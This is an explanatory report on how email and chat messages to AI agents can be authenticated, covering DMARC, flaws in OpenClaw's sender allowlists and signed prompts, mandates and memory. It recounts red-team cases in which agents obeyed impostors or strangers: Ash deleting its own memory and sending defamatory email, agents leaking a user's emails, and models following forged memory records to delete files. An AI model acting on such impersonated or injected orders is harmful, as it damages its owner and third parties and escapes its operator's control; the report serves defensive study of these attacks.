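The warning may have helped, but the experiment was too small to show it. If warnings had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about 13% of such experiments. More than a third of the people who opened the email with a warning still clicked. The study tested only one warning and one email, and a differently designed warning might work better.

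After Hu and Wang shared their results with Google, Gmail added a more prominent warning for forged Gmail addresses and stopped showing contacts' photos beside unverified messages in its mobile app. Liu and colleagues found that Gmail, Zoho and the Polish service Onet all displayed warnings on mail that failed DMARC. But a bug kept Gmail's warning from appearing on some forwarded forgeries that had already got past the server.

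### Evidence that enforcement reduces forgery

The best evidence that DMARC works comes from organisations that criminals impersonate heavily. HMRC, the UK tax authority, was a frequent target because so many people expect to hear from it about tax refunds. HMRC says criminals sent about half a billion phishing emails a year in 2014 and 2015 that claimed to come from @HMRC.gov.uk. The number fell by 300 million in 2016, after HMRC introduced DMARC across its domains. In *Combatting phishing* (2016), HMRC's head of cyber security credited DMARC for the fall.

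The figures are HMRC's own and there was no comparison group, so some of the fall could have had other causes. But DMARC blocks this kind of forgery, and a change in criminals' general interest in tax scams is unlikely to explain so large a fall in a single year.

Security Affairs reported that it had become almost impossible to send mail from HMRC's official domain, yet criminals were still distributing malware in HMRC's name in 2017. HMRC reported in 2018 that it had asked for the removal of 20,750 scam web links in the period from June 2017, up from 16,069 in the previous 12 months. Some criminals may have moved to other domains, though HMRC may also have become better at finding scams. Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director, had predicted that the programme's success would lead attackers to change their behaviour.

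UKAuthority's *NCSC claims big drop in government email scams* reports a similar improvement across the wider British government, with messages forged from @gov.uk addresses falling consistently during 2017. In August 2018, the NCSC stopped a campaign of more than 200,000 emails that claimed to come from a British airport and asked people to pay a fee to receive a refund. Computer Weekly reports that the senders used a gov.uk address that didn't exist. Protection therefore has to cover unregistered names as well as those in use.

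Google's figures cover far more mail but are less direct evidence. Kumaran wrote in 2023 that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received had fallen by 75% after Google began to require some form of authentication in 2022. After the stricter rules for bulk senders, Google reported a further 65% reduction and 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, according to *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* from Valimail, which sells DMARC services.

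An unauthenticated message isn't necessarily forged. If a shop that sent unsigned newsletters starts signing them, Google's count of unauthenticated mail falls even though nobody has stopped a forgery. A criminal who authenticates mail from a newly registered domain also lowers the count. Google's figures show that its rules changed how senders behave and suggest that less forged mail reached users, but they don't show how much less.

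### Why fraud losses can't measure DMARC

Losses from business email compromise remain high. The FBI received 24,768 complaints about it in 2025, with an average reported loss of about $123,000. Reported losses totaled $3.05 billion, second only to those from investment fraud.

The total includes several kinds of fraud that DMARC was never meant to stop, so it doesn't by itself show that DMARC has failed. Under the FBI's definition, a business email compromise may involve a hijacked mailbox, a phone call or a virtual meeting. The published figures don't separate these from forged email. They also don't show how many of the emails used the exact domain of the person they impersonated, whether that domain had an enforcement policy, or whether the victim's server followed it.

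Comparison is harder still because the FBI gives each complaint only one crime type and has a separate category for phishing and spoofing, which also covers text messages and phone calls. That category had 191,561 complaints and $215.8 million in losses. A complaint about a forged email may fall under either heading, depending on how the victim described the crime and how an analyst classified it.

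The totals also depend on who reports. CyberScoop points out that an unknown number of victims never contact the FBI, so reported losses could rise because more victims report them, even if fraud stays the same.

Even complete figures would have to be compared with what criminals would have stolen without DMARC. A criminal who can no longer forge the supplier's domain might register a similar one and collect the same $4,000. DMARC would then have blocked the forgery without reducing the company's loss.

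## How can an agent check that an email or chat message comes from its user?

An agent can't ignore every instruction that arrives by email or chat, because some of them come from its user. Some products let people direct an agent from a chat app on their phone, and an operator could also accept requests by email. In the invoice example, the email asking for one more payment may have come from a criminal or from the finance employee, writing from a train.

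Checking whether a message comes from the user is in one respect easier than checking a stranger's mail, because the operator knows in advance who the user is and can store their address or account number. The software then only has to compare each new message with that record. But in several cases published in 2026, agents or the software around them relied instead on the display name, which anyone can change.

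### How OpenClaw takes commands by chat

OpenClaw is an open-source program, first released in November 2025, that connects a language model to the user's computer and to chat apps such as Telegram, Slack and WhatsApp. Someone who messages the agent can have it run programs, edit files or browse the web. The person who installs OpenClaw is usually both its operator and its user.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes how OpenClaw checks who sent a message. Each chat app has an adapter, code that receives the message and checks whether the sender is on an allowlist of people who may direct the agent. If so, the adapter passes the message to the gateway, a central program that routes it to the model. Because ordinary software checks the sender before the model reads the message, a persuasive message can't change the result.

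When more than one person can message an agent privately, OpenClaw's documentation recommends either a strict allowlist or "pairing", a one-time approval of each new sender. The security model assumes one trusted operator per gateway, so everyone who can message the agent can use all of its tools. An allowlist restricts who can instruct the agent, but doesn't limit what each person can ask it to do. For example, a company couldn't use an allowlist alone to let a finance employee request payments but allow only a colleague to confirm new bank details.

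The allowlist also checks only a message's sender, even when the message includes other people's words. By default, OpenClaw gives the model any quoted replies and earlier messages in the thread, even from people who aren't on the list. If the employee replies to a stranger's message with "please deal with this", the reply passes the check and the model receives the stranger's text too. Operators can turn on a filter that removes text from people who aren't on the list.

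OpenClaw doesn't ask for confirmation by default either. Its agents can run commands on the host computer without an approval prompt, which the documentation describes as a deliberate choice for a single trusted operator. Email seems to get less trust than chat, since a Gmail option that allows "unsafe external content" is on a list of dangerous settings that operators should leave off in normal use.

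### What happened when strangers posed as the owner

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested what OpenClaw agents do when people other than the user can message them. In February 2026, they set up six agents on separate virtual machines and gave them email accounts and accounts on the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command on their own machines and edit their own instructions. Four of them, including Ash, ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, and the other two, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

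Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. Each agent had an "owner", who had set it up and controlled its permissions. The study calls everyone else a non-owner. The researchers wanted to find out which failures were possible, so they didn't measure how often each one happened.

A researcher who was not Ash's owner repeatedly asked it for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and referred the requests to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash refused again because the account number behind the name had not changed.

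The researcher next opened a new private channel with Ash under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation from there, and it accepted the researcher as its owner because of the name and tone. It then followed orders to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and character. The researcher also changed Ash's name and reassigned administrative access to it.

Shapira and colleagues suggest including the owner's permanent account number in the agent's instructions, along with the name. This implies that Ash's instructions gave only the name. In the first channel, Ash could compare the sender's account number with the one on the same person's earlier messages, but in the new channel it had nothing to compare the number with.

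Several researchers had already failed to impersonate an owner, so an operator who tested Ash a few times might have concluded it was safe. After the two weeks ended, another researcher used the same method to pose as Chris and report an invented emergency. Ash emailed its contacts defamatory claims about a named person, and other participants began asking about the message within minutes.

### Orders from people who didn't pretend to be the owner

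People often didn't need to impersonate an agent's owner to get it to comply. The agents Doug and Mira carried out most of a non-owner's file and command requests, even when the requests had no clear purpose. After another non-owner claimed to be short of time, Ash gave them a list of 124 emails, mostly unrelated to them, and later the contents of nine. The agents had a designated owner, but they often treated a request as acceptable if it didn't look harmful.

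Another researcher who was not Ash's owner persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to save a link to the document in its memory file. The researcher could still edit the document on the website that hosted it, and later added new rules. Ash refused to follow them about half the time, but the researcher reworded them after each refusal until Ash complied. Following these rules, Ash removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked.

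Checking the sender of each message alone wouldn't have prevented this. Even if Ash's real owner had approved the first version, that approval couldn't cover rules that somebody added later. An operator who lets an agent follow a shared document needs to control who can edit it, or store a fixed copy and review each change.

Some attempts failed. An agent refused to pass on a fake system announcement and dismissed more than 14 variations of text formatted to look like a configuration change. Another agent, Jarvis, disclosed a bank account number from its owner's mail but later refused to edit the stored email when the same researcher claimed the number was wrong. Shapira and colleagues caution that their experiments were simple case studies and that an attack that failed in them could still succeed elsewhere.

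Doug and Mira also refused to cooperate with a researcher who emailed them from a personal address, claimed to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts. To check the claim, they asked for confirmation on Discord, where Andy replied that he was still their creator. The agents treated this as proof. Their conclusion was correct, but an impostor in control of the account could have written the same reply.

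### The maintainers' objection

OpenClaw's maintainers objected that the researchers had tested it on a shared Discord server full of hostile people, when it was designed as a personal assistant for one user. OpenClaw Report's *The Premise*, an anonymous commentary that sides with the maintainers, attributes this objection to Peter Steinberger and another member of the core team, Vignesh. The maintainers also complained that the study didn't compare OpenClaw with any similar product.

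Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't follow OpenClaw's security advice to keep untrusted people out of an agent's chat channels. Some of their results are therefore weaker evidence about ordinary installations. OpenClaw assumes that anyone who can message an agent shares its authority, so it isn't surprising that the agents Doug and Mira took orders from non-owners. A comparison with other products would have helped to show whether OpenClaw, the models or the unusual permissions caused the failures.

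The objection is less convincing for companies that share an agent. Another version of OpenClaw's documentation allows for a team whose members trust each other, and for group chats within it. Colleagues can trust each other and still have different rights over payments. An operator who follows the advice to keep strangers out depends on the allowlist, which had the same weakness as Ash.

### The flaw in OpenClaw's trusted-sender lists

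Suwansathit and colleagues examined 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026, of which 119 concerned the chat adapters. They analysed an earlier set of 35 adapter advisories in more detail. Thirteen of those arose because the adapter compared the allowlist with a name the sender could change.

The chat service Nextcloud Talk, for example, gives each user a permanent ID and a display name. If an operator put "alice" on the list, the adapter admitted both the user whose ID was "alice" and anyone who had chosen "alice" as a display name.

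Telegram gives each account a permanent number and lets its holder register a username that, unlike a display name, no other account can have at the same time. If the holder gives up the username, someone else can claim it, along with any access that an OpenClaw operator had granted to it. OpenClaw's Telegram adapter accepted listed usernames by design, and the developers' automated test for this passed. GCVE's *CVE-2026-28480* lists versions before 2026.2.14 as affected.

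The mistake remained in other adapters after the Telegram fix. In June, IANS's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026) reported that the security engineer Philip Garabandic had found five more cases by using an AI-driven tool to search for repeats of OpenClaw's earlier flaws. VPN Central's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* lists the affected platforms as Slack, Discord, Matrix, Zalo and Microsoft Teams.

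These flaws were harder to notice because an adapter could check permanent account numbers correctly whenever a message arrived. The problem came earlier, when OpenClaw started up and converted the names on the allowlist into account numbers. If a stranger had taken a listed name before a restart, the software could record the stranger's number as the trusted one, and every later check would accept the stranger as the user. On Zalo, group names could cause the same confusion.

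An attacker needed an account on the chat platform but no special rights there. OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026), the advisory for Slack, rates the flaw's severity at 8.6 out of 10 and gives 2026.5.3 as the first stable version with a fix. OSV's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026) says the Discord flaw affected versions before 2026.5.7. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53811* (2026) describes the same weakness in the Matrix adapter. The advisories describe what an attacker could do, which depends on the tools each operator has given the agent.

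The maintainers responded by requiring permanent IDs to match. Operators can still turn on name matching for eight chat services, including Slack, Discord and Teams, but the setting is now called "dangerouslyAllowNameMatching", and OpenClaw's security audit reports it as a risk.

### Why the mistake kept coming back

Suwansathit and colleagues blame the design of OpenClaw's adapters. Each adapter had its own code for identifying senders, so developers made the same choice repeatedly, and a fix in one adapter left the others unchanged. The researchers argue that a single shared function that accepted only permanent identifiers would have prevented all 13 earlier flaws. The five later discoveries support this argument because they came after the maintainers had fixed the problem elsewhere.

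Names are also more convenient, because an operator knows a colleague's name but probably has to look up a long account number. An earlier Discord fix kept this convenience. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25425* (2026) describes a flaw in which the software simplified names before comparing them, so two different names could become identical. After the fix in version 2026.2.22, the software used account numbers where it could find them, but operators could still list names and got only a warning from the security audit.

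Converting old lists carries a similar risk. The Telegram fix came with a repair tool that looks up each listed username and replaces it with the current holder's account number. If someone else had already taken the username, the tool would make the wrong person's access permanent. Somebody who knows the user needs to confirm the number once, for example by having the user send a message while the two are in the same room.

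A permanent number is useful only if the chat service supplied it. Many services deliver messages to an agent's software as web requests and attach a cryptographic code that shows where each request came from. Another ten of the 35 advisories concerned adapters that didn't check these codes properly. Someone who could send requests directly to such an adapter might be able to claim any account number, just as a forged email can contain any address.

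### Why DMARC can't identify the employee

For commands by email, the operator could first store the finance employee's exact address. The software would accept a message only if the From line contained that address and the message passed DMARC. The software should require a pass regardless of the policy the domain owner has published.

Checking both DMARC and the stored address can catch impersonators that DMARC alone would miss. A message from a similar-looking domain, or from a free email account with the employee's display name, may pass DMARC, but its address won't match the stored one. If a stranger forges the exact address from an unauthorised machine, the message should fail DMARC.

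But DMARC authenticates the company's domain, not the employee. The company's mail server can use the same DKIM key to sign mail from the finance employee, an intern and the chief executive. A valid signature doesn't show that the right person was logged in when the server signed the message.

The part of the address before the @ sign is therefore only as reliable as the company's mail server. If the server lets staff or office software send from any address at the company, a colleague's message could pass DMARC and exactly match the finance employee's stored address. A colleague can't easily do this if the server ties each login to one address. The operator can check which addresses each login may use when the assistant and the mail server belong to the same company. If the user writes from an outside provider, the operator has to trust that provider's controls.

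Even a well-run server identifies only the login used to send a message, so someone other than the employee may have written it. The employee may have given an assistant access to the mailbox or left a computer unlocked. An intruder who has taken over the mailbox can send a message that passes all the same checks as a genuine one. So could another AI agent with permission to send mail from the account, if a prompt injection got it to write to the payment assistant.

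### What each check would add in the invoice example

The email in the employee's name asks the assistant to pay an extra invoice today, into an account the company has never used. The table compares four checks the operator could require before the assistant treats such a message as the employee's request. The check on account numbers also applies if the request comes by chat.

| Check | What a pass shows | Who can still get through | Cost to the employee |
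|---|---|---|---|
| DMARC pass and exact address | The company's domain authorised a message with the employee's address | An intruder in the mailbox, or a colleague if the server lets staff use each other's addresses | Very little, but the employee must use the listed address, and some forwarded mail will fail |
| Permanent account number | The message came from the chat account on the operator's list | Anyone who controls the account, or a stranger whose number the operator listed by mistake | A one-time set-up, repeated after a change of account |
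| Confirmation in a logged-in application | Someone logged in as the employee approved the payment | Anyone with that login, or a criminal who has deceived the employee | An interruption for each payment |
| Second factor, such as a security key | The person logging in or approving also had the employee's device | Someone who has the device and password, takes over an open session or deceives the employee | An extra step, and a delay if the employee loses the device |

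The first two checks need little effort from the employee, so the operator can run them on every message. They stop most impersonators who have no access to the employee's accounts. Neither can distinguish the employee from an intruder who has that access, so a payment to a new account needs a further check.

### Confirmation through a second channel

If the email passes the first check, the assistant could prepare the payment without sending it, and the company's finance application could ask the employee to log in and approve it. If an intruder controlled only the mailbox, the employee would see a payment they had never requested.

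The confirmation has to use a route that the suspected intruder doesn't control. If the assistant replied to the email and asked whether it was genuine, the intruder could answer yes, as an impostor could have done on Discord in the test of Doug and Mira. Confirming through a separate application may not be safe either. If the employee uses the same password for email and the finance system, or can reset the finance password by email, an intruder in the mailbox may be able to open both.

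A second factor reduces this risk because the intruder would also need the employee's phone or security key. A criminal can still get an employee to type a one-time code into a fake login page and then use the code immediately. Security keys resist this because they work only with the website where the employee registered them. But a second factor used only at login won't stop someone who takes over an open session, so the operator can ask for it again when a risky payment needs approval.

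The employee also has to see what they are approving. A prompt that says only "Continue with the invoice payment?" leaves out the new account number. The application should show the recipient, account number and amount directly from the prepared payment, because a summary written by the model could repeat false information from the invoice. After approval, the application must send exactly that payment. OpenClaw similarly protects commands that need approval on a connected computer. It stores the prepared command and, after creating the approval request, rejects any change to the command.

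An employee who has to confirm forty ordinary invoices a week may stop reading the details. OpenClaw leaves approval prompts off by default, which shows how much developers value convenience. The operator could require confirmation only for unusual requests, such as a payment to a new account or a large payment. In the invoice example, the assistant could pay a known supplier when the employee asks in the chat, and ask for confirmation only when the extra request arrives by email.

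Strict checks can also lock out the real user. When the researcher posing as Andy offered Doug other forms of proof, such as a photograph, Doug replied that the sender controlled all of them. That was a good reason to refuse, but a real owner who had lost both accounts would have gotten the same answer. The operator needs to arrange a recovery method in advance, such as a visit to the IT department, so that the agent doesn't have to judge new kinds of proof during an emergency.

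None of these checks would help if a criminal deceived the employee with a false invoice and the employee then sent the email themselves. The employee would pass the second-factor check and approve the payment in good faith. But the operator's rule about new bank details would still require a second member of the finance team, who could call the supplier on the number already on file.

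## What does signing an instruction prove to an agent?

A login shows that a request came through the finance employee's account, but the assistant's software may then store the request, pass it to other programs and act on it hours later. A signature can stay attached to the request, so software can check at every stage who issued it and whether anyone has changed it.

Researchers have proposed signing users' requests, records in an agent's memory and individual steps of a task. The proposals differ most in what happens after the signature check. In some, the model reads the marked text along with everything else and has to treat it as the mark indicates. In others, ordinary software keeps unsigned text out of the context window or blocks unsigned actions.

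### Signatures and keyed hashes

A digital signature, like DKIM's, uses a private key for signing and a public key for checking, while a keyed hash, usually HMAC, uses one secret key for both. To make a keyed hash, software computes a short string from the text and the key. Anyone who holds the key can check the string by computing it again. Because every holder can also make new strings, a valid string shows only that someone with the key produced it. If the finance system and the mail assistant share a key, an outsider can't tell which of them created a record.

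Both checks reveal whether somebody has changed the text. Neither stops someone from replaying an old message, so many systems include the time or a single-use number in the signed text.

### Marks that the model has to respect

The earliest of these proposals, *Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024), replaced sensitive words in the user's commands with secret ones and used no cryptography. A program built on GPT-4 rewrote "delete" as "toeowx" before the request reached the main model. The main model was supposed to produce a working deletion command only for "toeowx", so a stranger who wrote "delete" in an email would not trigger a deletion.

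Suo tried this with GPT-4 and with a fine-tuned version of the small model ChatGLM-6B. No unsigned command led to a deletion. GPT-4 carried out all of the user's signed commands, while the smaller model carried out 73% to 100%, depending on how the user phrased them. But the attackers in this test sent only ordinary commands without the secret word. The word is the same every time and doesn't depend on the file, so anyone who learned it could delete anything. Software runs whatever command the model produces, without checking where the word came from.

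*FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses HMAC to create five secret tags for each query. Two mark the user's instruction and the outside text. The other three mark the model's reasoning, its answer to the user, and its answer to any other instruction. The model may answer an injected instruction, but it has to put that answer under the last of these tags. A simple program then keeps only the answer to the user.

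Wang and colleagues report attack success rates near zero on GPT-3.5. On Llama 3, the rate was zero even for attacks optimised with access to the model's internals. The program enforces the tags exactly, but the model decides which answer goes under which tag. If the model mistakes the supplier's sentence for the user's instruction, the program accepts the result.

*From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) later compared FATH with its own method in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. Compared with no defence, FATH reduced the attack success rate from 69.4% to 2.8% on DeepSeek-Chat, from 44.4% to 13.9% on GPT-4o-mini, and from 69.4% to zero on GPT-5-Chat.

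*Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) uses real signatures. The operator's software wraps each piece of text in a "fence" that gives its type, source and trust rating, then signs the text and these details together. A gateway checks every signature before the model reads anything, and rejects the whole prompt if one fails. The model must then follow instructions only from sections rated as trusted.

Peh asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate restaurant reviews, some of which contained an injection asking for an impossible score. The injection succeeded in 260 of 300 attempts without signed fences and in none of 300 with them. But the fenced prompts also told the model to ignore commands in untrusted sections. Peh didn't test the same instructions with unsigned tags, so the experiment doesn't show whether the signatures stopped any of these injections. In a separate test, the signature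 check did lead the gateway to reject a single forged fence.

The operator's software signs even the stranger's review, which it rates "untrusted", so a valid signature shows who assigned the rating, not who wrote the review. If the software wrongly rates a pasted email as trusted, that rating also gets a valid signature. Special tokens already make role labels hard to forge, so the fences mainly add detail about sources. For example, they could label two emails from the same mail tool with different sources.

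*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) combines similar tags with an integrity hash for each prompt. Software can reject a prompt whose hash doesn't match, and the model receives instructions to distrust outside content. In one of the paper's examples, hidden text in an invoice gets a financial assistant to replace the supplier's account number. The hash wouldn't help if the invoice already contained that text when it arrived.

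A2AS also includes "behavior certificates", which limit what the agent's code can do. A certificate could make the assistant read-only regardless of what the model decides, but then the assistant couldn't pay anyone. The suggested rule that a person must confirm bank accounts is text in the context window, so it works only if the model follows it. Neelou and colleagues report no test results, and acknowledge that models may interpret such rules differently.

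### How ten models treated requests found in memory

Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested how models respond to a request in an agent's memory, the notes its software keeps between tasks. The agent managed files and could delete them. Its rules required it to follow the most authoritative instructions and did not forbid deletion.

Leong gave ten models a memory record that falsely claimed authority and called for a deletion. In two other versions, Leong used the prompt to tell the model to check the record for signs of forgery first. The longer version also included an instruction to continue with the user's request afterwards. The table shows how many of 150 trials ended in a command to delete.

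| Model | No request to check | Short request to check | Longer request to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 150 | 6 | 150 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 150 | 135 | 150 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 150 | 10 | 58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

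Asking for a check stopped the deletions on most models, but small changes to the test had large effects. GPT-5.5 obeyed the forged record in 28 of 150 trials in this test. Two days later, with a shorter record in a different part of the conversation, it obeyed in all 150.

Leong also tried a casual deletion request from a colleague who claimed no authority but said the folder held old scratch files. All ten models obeyed, each in 71 to 150 of its 150 trials, including both Claude models, which had never obeyed the forged record. The agent's rules allowed deletion, but the models had no evidence of who had written the request. The result fits Ye and colleagues' view that models often resist text because it looks like an attack, not because they have identified its source.

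Stricter rules made forged records much less effective. In a test of 15 models whose rules forbade deletion, forged records led to deletion commands in 1.76% of 7,500 trials. GPT-4.1-mini issued almost all of those commands.

The rates also depended on what counted as a failure. Leong tested 29 models with 50 differently worded records. The rules did not forbid deletion, but a second record protected one folder. On average, 1.21% of trials ended in a deletion command that named the protected folder. Including commands to delete a folder containing it raised the figure to 12.9%, and including any deletion raised it to 20.2%. Leong had chosen the first measure in advance and added the second after seeing the data.

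The August version of the study made the stronger claim that GPT-4.1-mini recognised forged authority in nearly every trial and obeyed anyway. Leong withdrew that claim in October. The keyword search behind it had counted responses as recognising forgery even when they stated that there was no sign of it. In the new tests, models expressed doubt before only 25 of the 509 deletions that followed a request to check. Leong has released no data or code, and nobody has independently replicated the results.

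### What signed memory stopped

Leong then had software, instead of the model, decide whether to accept each memory record. Every legitimate record carried an HMAC string, which the software checked before the record could enter the context window. Leong submitted 750 bad records that were unsigned, signed with the wrong key, altered, out of date or already used.

The software rejected all 750 before any model ran. This shows that the code worked as designed, but it doesn't show how well the software would withstand a determined attacker. Leong's other tests found one fault, which Leong fixed. The age check had accepted a record dated ten minutes in the future, though only someone with the key could have made such a record.

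### Why unsigned tool output still got through

The software checked only memory records. Tool output entered the context window by another route, so it could still carry a false claim of authority to the model.

Leong recommends checking every channel that accepts outside text. In a simulation with 37 models, Leong replaced unverified text in memory records and tool output with a notice that verification had failed. None of the 10,245 responses then contained the forbidden command.

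A mail assistant can't use this solution as it stands. Suppliers don't have the operator's key, so software that removed all unsigned text would remove their invoices. The mail tool could sign every email it fetched, but the signature would show only that the tool had fetched the email, which the tool label already shows.

Leong tested a case in which a legitimate program signs a stranger's request. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its own authority for somebody else's purpose. The signature was valid, so the request reached the model.

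In a second check, software allowed a deletion only if the agent had a digital permit, called a capability token, for the folder concerned. It blocked all 83 attempts to delete something outside the permitted folder, including 34 that used a link inside the folder to reach a file elsewhere. A simpler check of the file path would have allowed those 34. But when the stranger's request named something inside the folder, the agent deleted it in 31 of 42 trials. Both checks worked as designed, but they had no way to detect that nobody with authority had wanted the deletion.

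### Signed prompts that record where they came from

An agent rarely carries out a request in one step. To pay this week's invoices, the assistant might first write itself an instruction to search the mailbox, then another to read each attachment. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, propose signing these derived instructions too, so that the user's limits apply to all of them. Each one becomes a package:

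*P* = (text, identifier, parent, policy, signature)

The package contains an instruction, the parent instruction it came from, a policy that defines what the instruction may do, the user's original request, and a signature that covers all the other parts. Software checks the package before any tool runs.

The policy for a new step combines three others:

allowed(step) = allowed(parent) ∩ allowed(tool) ∩ allowed(organisation)

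denied(step) = denied(parent) ∪ denied(tool) ∪ denied(organisation)

A step can therefore use a resource only if its parent, the tool and the organisation all allow it, and it inherits every ban. This means a step never has more permissions than its parent. If the employee's request doesn't allow access to payroll files, no step derived from it can open them, even if an email leads the model to try.

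This limits the damage from an injection but doesn't show which steps came from one. The agent signs derived instructions with its own key, so if the supplier's email leads the model to write an unwanted step that the policy allows, that step gets a valid signature and a correct record of its parent. Rajagopalan and Rao suggest using another model to score how far each step has drifted from the original request, but an attacker might be able to mislead that model too.

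A chain of hashes protects the agent's history. After each action, software computes a new hash from the previous hash, the signature on the action and the action's result. Anyone who later alters the history breaks the chain. But if an email was malicious when it arrived, the chain preserves it unchanged.

The history can also store signed proof that an earlier step took place. In the invoice example, the payment tool could refuse to use new bank details without proof that a second member of the finance team had approved them.

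Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected every attack in a set of examples from six categories, with no false alarms. The system builds on the platform of MACAW Security, the company where Rajagopalan works.

### Signed steps and a gate on actions

Weng and colleagues go further and have a person sign the steps the agent may take. A member of staff lists these steps before the task begins. Each entry specifies a tool and either fixed values for its inputs or limits on them, such as a list of approved accounts.

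One signature covers the whole list because the steps form a chain. Each block contains a step and a hash of the next block:

block(*i*) = step(*i*) ‖ *H*(block(*i* + 1))

Here ‖ joins two pieces of text and *H* is a hash function. The staff member signs the hash of the first block together with the number of blocks. Nobody can then change, add, remove or reorder a step without breaking the chain.

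When the agent runs, ordinary software controls each action:

1. It checks the signature on the list.
2. It checks the next block against the hash it already trusts.
3. It gives that step to the model, which proposes a tool call.
4. It runs the call only if the tool and its inputs fit the signed step.
5. It moves to the next block and repeats the process.

The guarantee is that an attacker who can't forge a signature or break the hash function can't get the agent to run a tool call outside the signed steps, even if an injection controls the model completely.

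Weng and colleagues assume that staff keep their signing keys safe and that the hardware doing the cryptography is secure. They also assume that somebody can write the steps in advance, which excludes research and coding assistants that choose their own steps. The gate can't correct a mistake in the signed list, and it can control only the tools behind it.

They tested the system in AgentDojo with four models:

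| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, signed steps | Tasks completed without an attack, no defence | Tasks completed without an attack, signed steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 69.4% | 0% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.4% | 8.3% | 50.0% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 69.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 69.4% | 0% | 58.3% | 58.3% |

The remaining 8.3% came from a task where the attacker only wanted the model to mention a certain hotel. This required no tool call, so the gate had nothing to block. An assistant with signed steps could likewise give the employee a false summary of an invoice.

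A second test was closer to the invoice example. In 85 cases, the agent had to use a financial tool, and the injection was an instruction to use the same tool with a different recipient or amount. Without the gate, the attack succeeded in 51.8% of cases on DeepSeek-Chat, 100% on GPT-4o-mini and 9.4% on GPT-5 with reasoning. GPT-5's low rate is misleading because the model produced a usable tool call in only 12 cases, and eight of those calls used the attacker's details. With the gate, the attack never succeeded on any of the three models.

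The drop in performance was clearer on longer office tasks. Without an attack, the agent fully completed five of 30 tasks with no defence and four with signed steps. When Weng and colleagues planted injections in its files, the agent followed them in six tasks with no defence and in none with signed steps.

### How much of the payment the signature covers

In the 85 financial cases, the signed step already contained the right details, so the gate could reject anything else. But when the finance employee asks the assistant to pay this week's invoices, the employee usually doesn't have those details, and the assistant is expected to find them.

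The employee could read each invoice and sign a step that pays an exact amount, such as $4,000, to the supplier's usual account. No email could then change the payment, but the employee would have done much of the assistant's work. Or the employee could sign a step that allows payments of up to $5,000 to any approved supplier. The assistant would then take the amount from the email, so a supplier who added $900 to the bill could receive the extra money under a valid signature.

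If the employee signs only the original request, the signature shows that the request is genuine and unaltered. It doesn't show that the model's later steps serve the request, or that a stranger's text didn't influence them. Leong's confused deputy shows that this gap matters in practice. Rajagopalan and Rao's policies narrow it by limiting what any step can do. Weng and colleagues close it only for the details that a person has fixed in advance. To close it for the rest, software would have to track how the stranger's data affects each action.

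### Signed mandates for purchases

Online shopping raises the same choice between signing an exact action and signing its limits. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) with more than 60 payment and technology companies. AP2 uses signed "mandates" to record what a buyer has authorised an agent to buy. Shops and banks can check this record if somebody disputes a purchase.

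The first version has two main kinds of mandate for buyers. When the buyer is present, they sign a cart mandate, which lists the exact items and price. The shop signs the cart too, so neither side can change it later without invalidating a signature. When the buyer won't be present, they sign an intent mandate in advance. It might allow an agent to buy two concert tickets for up to $200 when sales open. A third record, the payment mandate, shows the bank and card network that an agent was involved and whether the buyer was present.

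A valid cart mandate is strong evidence that someone with the buyer's key approved that exact purchase. An intent mandate proves only that they approved the limits. If an injection on a product page steers the agent to worse seats at $190, the purchase is still within those limits.

As of December 2026, AP2 is little more than a year old, but its signatures rely on well-established cryptography. The newer question is whether buyers will write limits narrow enough to protect them when they aren't there to approve the cart.

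### Proving which agent is calling

Operators of websites and online services also want to know which agent is contacting them. A program can give any name when it requests a page, so a shop that welcomes one company's assistant needs a way to recognise impostors.

A method called Web Bot Auth addresses this by signing web requests. The company behind an agent publishes a public key, and its software signs parts of each request, such as the site's address and the time. The website fetches the key and checks the signature, much as a mail server does with DKIM. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was already signing its requests in 2025, when the IETF formed a working group to standardise the method. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses the same kind of signature to help shops recognise approved shopping agents.

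A valid signature proves that the request came from software with access to the company's key. The website can then decide whether to trust that company's agents. But one company may run agents for millions of people, and the signature alone doesn't identify the person behind a request.

Services such as mailboxes and accounting systems often use another standard, OAuth, to connect software to a user's account. The user logs in and approves the connection, and the service issues an access token. The token shows that the user gave the software certain permissions. It usually remains valid for many actions, including ones the user never asked for.

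Suppose the false email in the employee's name persuades the assistant to pay a criminal through the company's bank. An injection doesn't change the assistant's keys, so the bank would receive a correctly signed request from the right agent, along with a token that the employee had approved. Neither would show that the employee wanted this payment. To confirm that, the bank would need the employee's own signature on the amount and the account number.

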